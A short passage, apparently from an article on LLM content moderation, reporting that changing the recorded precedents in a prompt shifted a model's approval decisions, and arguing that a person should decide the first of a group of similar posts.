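The recorded decisions also affected requests that were not close calls. Without past cases, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries. On those 45, changing the records of the near-copies moved its approval rate by 27 points (17 to 37). Less similar precedents had much less effect, and almost none on requests that DeepSeek always denied. A platform might therefore limit the damage by keeping near-copies of a disputed post out of the prompt until somebody has checked the first decision.

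Posner would leave close calls to people. He said in his lecture that if somebody has to flip a coin, it should be a human, "so we can argue about it". A platform can't have a person decide every borderline post, but it could have one decide the first of a group of similar posts and record the reason. The model could then follow that decision for the rest, and users would have a specific decision to dispute and a person responsible for it.
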